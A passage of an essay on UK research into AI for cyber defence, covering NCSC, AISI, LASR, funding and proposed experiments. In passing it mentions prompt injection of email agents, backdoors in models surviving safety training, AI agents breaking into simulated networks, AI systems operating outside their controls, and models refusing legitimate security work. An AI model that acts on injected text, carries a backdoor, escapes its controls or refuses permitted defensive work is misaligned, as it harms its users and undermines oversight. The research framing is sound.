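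The weakest premise is that a person must weigh each action. Spam filters and antivirus programs have long blocked messages and files without asking anyone, and the NCSC itself recommends automatic updates. People are responsible for the decision to automate a type of action, not for each instance of it. Chismon's own five considerations work the same way, helping an organisation decide which actions it can safely hand over. Kate also accepts that very fast attacks will require autonomous responses.

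OpenAI's two advantages are real, but not all defenders have them. Software makers have their own source code, but a hospital that buys its software usually doesn't, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. Access to frontier models is also uneven. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have found the models often refuse to help with security work because developers are trying to prevent misuse. OpenAI responded with a more permissive model for defenders it has vetted. Meanwhile, some criminals get commercial models through illegal resellers.

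The window may also be too short, since AISI puts open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI also wrote in an April action plan that such capabilities tend to spread quickly. The hospital in the example above, whose numbers are invented, needed 18 months to clear its backlog. Any organisation that takes longer to install patches than attackers take to catch up will get little from the advantage.

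A more sceptical reply is that defenders don't need AI to deal with fast, automated attacks because such attacks are not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread between networks by itself in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Two months earlier, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used. Organisations that had installed it were safe from that route of infection, however fast WannaCry spread. This supports Chismon's advice to keep improving security "the traditional way" while agentic defence develops. The example is less convincing about the future, because WannaCry used one fixed exploit and couldn't look for another way in when it failed, whereas the AI agents in AISI's simulated attacks could.

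The NCSC has good grounds for claiming that AI is changing what defenders can do, at least those who make software. Far more organisations only run software, and the most visible change for them so far is that they have more patches to install.

### What researchers could test next

Martin reported in September that the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda on "AI for Cyber Defence" as part of its work on Cyber Shield. The AI chapter came out a month later and may or may not be the agenda he meant.

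One question is how to tell whether an AI-written patch is good enough to install without specialist review. Researchers could collect several hundred patches that pass all their tests, some written by AI and some by people, and ask the software's maintainers to judge them without knowing who wrote which. They could then follow the same patches for a year after release and count how many caused problems that both the tests and the maintainers had missed.

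Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that become public, so organisations with a backlog of patches also need to know which ones can wait. A model could rank the patches each month, and researchers could later check whether the flaws near the top were the ones attackers exploited. An accurate ranking would most help organisations with few security staff.

It is hard to know which intrusions an AI agent has failed to detect. Researchers could hire testers to break into willing organisations at unannounced times, then compare how many intrusions analysts notice, and how quickly, with and without AI. Because the testers would know exactly what they had done, researchers could identify what the analysts missed.

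Automated response needs a safe way to build a track record before anyone relies on it. An agent could run alongside a human team for several months and log the actions it would have taken, without permission to take them. Specialists could then work out which of those actions would have stopped an attack and which would have caused an outage. Comparing those results with the agent's performance in simulation would partly answer Sehgal's doubt about live systems.

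*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, adds the problem of trust between agents and their operators. Analysts waste time if they repeat a reliable agent's work out of distrust, and they approve mistakes if they trust an unreliable agent. Researchers could insert deliberate errors into an agent's recommendations and measure how many the analysts catch, how this changes late in a shift, and whether the agent's explanations make them more or less careful.

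## Who can do the research

Experiments like these need skilled researchers, funding and often permission to use a company's model or break into an organisation's network. No single body in the UK can supply all of that. Universities have the researchers but little money, while AISI has money and access to models. The AI companies can study their own systems more closely than anyone else can, if they choose to.

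### Universities and their institutes

The NCSC helps to fund several research institutes, each linking researchers at different universities who work on one subject. GCHQ and the UK's research councils set up the first in 2012. The institutes include RISCS, VeTSS, one for hardware and one for industrial control systems. None focuses mainly on AI, but a question about analysts who trust an AI agent too much would suit RISCS, and one about proving what an agent cannot do would suit VeTSS.

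The NCSC and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council also recognise some universities as Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, based on the quality and amount of their existing work. The title may attract students and partners, but it does not include research funding, so a centre will usually have to win a grant before it can take up a question from the AI chapter.

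Lancaster, one of the universities to have held the title, led a review of AI security research for DSIT. The lead author, Edward Austin, said in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* that the security of AI "goes beyond the models themselves" and that researchers need to look at whole systems throughout their lifecycle. One likely reason for the gap is that models are easier to access than whole systems. A doctoral student can download an open model and attack it the same afternoon, whereas getting permission to study a hospital's AI system, including its servers, suppliers and staff, may take months of negotiation.

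### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is closer to the subject of the new chapter. The government launched it at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024 with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal. According to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead with new AI security research lab*, the government meant this first round of funding to be "catalytic" and encourage industry to add more.

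Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, sponsored a LASR call on the AI supply chain. Its topics included hidden backdoors in models that organisations get from elsewhere. The call was open from 14 March to 16 July 2026, when LASR had no doctoral places on offer. It was for "solution providers and innovators", so it suited a company with a tool for finding backdoors better than an academic studying why backdoors survive safety training.

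LASR defines AI security as protecting AI systems, their data and their infrastructure from attack. Its stated mission is wider and covers risks "to and from AI", but other bodies may be a better fit for someone who wants to study how criminals use AI agents.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is much bigger. The government set it up in November 2023, and it has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports.

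AISI's own list of questions, *Our Research Agenda*, resembles a problem book. AISI hopes it will interest other researchers and encourage funders to support the field. In one planned study, people with little hacking experience would attempt a range of cyber tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. Comparing the groups would show how far AI turns amateurs into competent attackers, which testing a model alone cannot do. AISI also wants to know which kinds of organisation are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks, and how to give defenders better access to powerful models than attackers have.

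AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. A question about how a small firm should limit what its email agent can do probably wouldn't qualify.

### The AI companies

AI companies have information that nobody else has, including their training data, their unreleased models and records of how customers use and misuse the released ones. They share some of it. Anthropic's researchers contributed to the data poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

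They can also outspend everyone else. Reuters, in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), put Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year at more than $12 billion, over a thousand times LASR's first round of funding. Most of Anthropic's spending presumably had nothing to do with security research, but a company with such a budget can assign a team to a question the week it appears.

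Commercial interests affect which questions companies that build AI agents choose to study. A company has good reason to learn how to make its own agent resist prompt injection, but less reason to publish a comparison in which a rival's agent does better, or a finding that customers should not yet give any such agent access to their email.

### What the government added in October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the government set out measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look for ways to identify and report near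 misses.

Near-miss reports could be the most useful of these measures for researchers. Aviation investigators learn a lot from aircraft that almost collided, and AI security has much less of this kind of evidence. However, the government has not settled the details, and confidential reports to a regulator would not help universities.

The sums came later, most of them on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget followed on 28 October, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports two further items for cyber security.

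| Sum | Recipient | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| £120m | AISI | Testing models, research and technical standards | 24 October |
| £70m | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | Using AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | 24 October |
| £60m | National Cyber Shield | Defending networks with AI agents; includes a £25m challenge fund | 24 October |
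| £40m | National Agentic Security Unit | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls | 28 October |
| £24m | Public services | Improving cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities | 28 October |

These items total £314 million. Only AISI's money and the challenge fund, together £145 million, are clearly for research or new technology, and the government has not set aside any of that for universities. The challenge fund is for AI and cyber security companies, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). AISI awards grants to outside researchers, so part of its £120 million may reach universities.

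The other items mainly pay for operations, which could still produce good data. If the NERV Centre recorded how long organisations took to fix each flaw it found, researchers could replace the invented numbers in the hospital example with real ones. There should be plenty of flaws to count, since Stan reports that AI tools had already found 500 previously unknown ones in parts of the public sector. The Treasury has not said when the centre's tools will come into use, or how far they will act without human oversight.

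The NCSC will also get money for an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, though Reuters notes that the government did not specify how much. This centre's job is to train government specialists, which sets it apart from the academic centres with similar names.

Lawyers and economists could do some of the work ahead. Koopman reports that ministers plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. Researchers could study, for example, whether software makers would patch faster if they had to pay for the damage.

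### Slow projects and fast models

A university often takes on a new question by recruiting a doctoral student, and a doctorate takes years. AcademicJobs' *Privacy and security risks in large language models* advertises a UK project with funding for up to three and a half years. Another notice, *Scholarship, Doctor of Philosophy, Security of AI Systems*, offered a place at Oxford from October 2026. A student who started then and took three and a half years would finish in spring 2030, about two years after the end of the period that the NCSC's latest threat assessment covers. Models change much faster. One model never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, but another released about four months later got through every time.

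Funders can respond with shorter projects. The *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) asked for work that would fit between 1 September 2024 and 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose an extension of up to a year, but the funders did not guarantee money for it. Seven months is long enough to test a defence against current attacks, but it is awkward for a university because few good researchers will leave a secure job for such a short contract, and a team may break up just as it gets its first results. Short projects also don't remove the delay before work starts. LASR's supply chain call was open for applications for four months.

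A better solution is to give the slow projects questions that will stay relevant for years. Prompt injection comes from the way language models process text, so a student who starts working on it in 2026 will probably still have a problem to study in 2030. Methods can also stay useful longer than results. The success rates that Nasr and colleagues measured will soon be out of date, but researchers can still test new defences by adapting the attack to each one, as that study did. This solution doesn't help with questions about what attackers can do today, which AISI and the companies are better placed to answer.

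### Access to models and computing power

How much this obstacle matters depends on the experiment. Testing how often an office AI agent follows instructions in a malicious email may require only an ordinary customer account and the supplier's consent. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires a version without safeguards, which AISI can get but most universities can't. Researchers have to train models themselves to find out whether a backdoor survives later stages of training.

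Training is the only part of the research that has to be expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, a hundred runs on AISI's hardest range would cost about $17,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. Researchers would still need permission to switch off the model's safeguards.

Researchers don't need permission to remove the safeguards from open-weight models or train them further. AISI estimates that the best of these models are only months behind closed models in cyber ability. That delay hardly matters in a three-year project. It matters more when a closed model has an ability that no earlier model had, because outside researchers can't study that ability until an open model catches up.

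For training, the UK has the AI Research Resource, a public computing service that the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report describes as free for researchers, businesses and start-ups. The 2025 Spending Review included money to expand its capacity twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. Security researchers will have to share that capacity with other AI users, and it will not give them access to a frontier company's training data.

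The companies could also give more researchers access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The cyber security items in the Treasury's announcement include nothing similar. A comparable offer for cyber security would remove much of the obstacle, but researchers would then depend on the companies whose products they were testing. They would need each company to agree in advance not to withdraw access because it disliked the results.

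### Secret and confidential evidence

Much of the best evidence about real attacks belongs to people who can't or won't share it. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister told an industry audience that the government has classified intelligence that industry cannot replicate, and that industry has speed and engineering talent that the government cannot replicate. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Few companies that have been attacked want to disclose how the intruder got in.

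Academics tend to study what they can observe. They can measure prompt injection repeatedly in a laboratory, but they can't investigate the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November without access to the underlying incident reports.

One reply is to give academics security clearance so that they could work on real cases. LASR is a partnership that includes both intelligence officials and academics. But a cleared academic might be unable to publish the results, a serious problem for a young researcher whose next job depends on publications, and other scientists then couldn't check the findings. Many of the UK's doctoral students come from abroad and might not qualify for clearance.

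Organisations can often publish a substitute for the secret evidence. AISI could describe how models got through its simulated network because the company in it doesn't exist. The NCSC could remove the names from its incident reports and publish totals, such as how many AI-assisted intrusions began with a stolen password and how many with an unpatched server. These totals would be unlikely to identify a victim and would help researchers decide which defences to study first. They would be less useful for understanding a rare or sophisticated attack, because the details that matter may have to stay secret.

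### How other bodies choose their questions

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the UK's, published *Research and Innovation Priorities* in November 2025. It lists 11 research areas, including AI-driven threat detection, which has ten questions. These include when a human should step in as AI takes over more network monitoring, and what datasets and test environments would show where defensive AI can protect the country's infrastructure.

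Much of the Irish list reflects Ireland being a small country that relies on foreign technology. It includes questions about dependence on foreign cloud providers, election interference, and the cost of EU rules for small firms. Ireland's NCSC also asks how to measure the effect of research on national resilience. An answer would help to show whether lists like these achieve anything.

The American project, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, is narrower. It was in progress in August 2026, and its experts will write a paper on protecting AI systems and leave aside the use of AI in attack and defence, whereas the NCSC's announcement begins with attackers and defenders. The National Academies put particular emphasis on where conventional models of cyber security stop working for AI. Prompt injection is one example, because no patch removes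 it.

In October 2026, 420 scientists called for more research on AI safety and containment, and for more openness when containment fails (*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, 2026).

A research agenda does not determine what gets funded. Ireland's NCSC says that a place on its list does not guarantee partnership or co-funding, but it hopes that government departments and other funders will take notice of the list. The US National Science Foundation awarded Indiana University $1.18 million to look for vulnerabilities in open AI models that scientists use, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The foundation makes its own funding decisions and does not have to follow the National Academies' agenda.

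In the UK, several bodies make these decisions. Research councils choose among universities' proposals, usually on the advice of other academics. LASR's partners and sponsors choose the subjects of its calls, AISI decides how to spend a budget set by ministers, and companies choose their own research. The NCSC has some influence as a funder of the institutes and a partner in LASR, but it can't make the others pay for a question because it appears in the AI chapter. For example, the question about the small firm's email agent is useful but could go unanswered. Academic reviewers may find it too practical, AISI has larger risks to address, and a company that sells such agents has little to gain from telling customers to restrict them.
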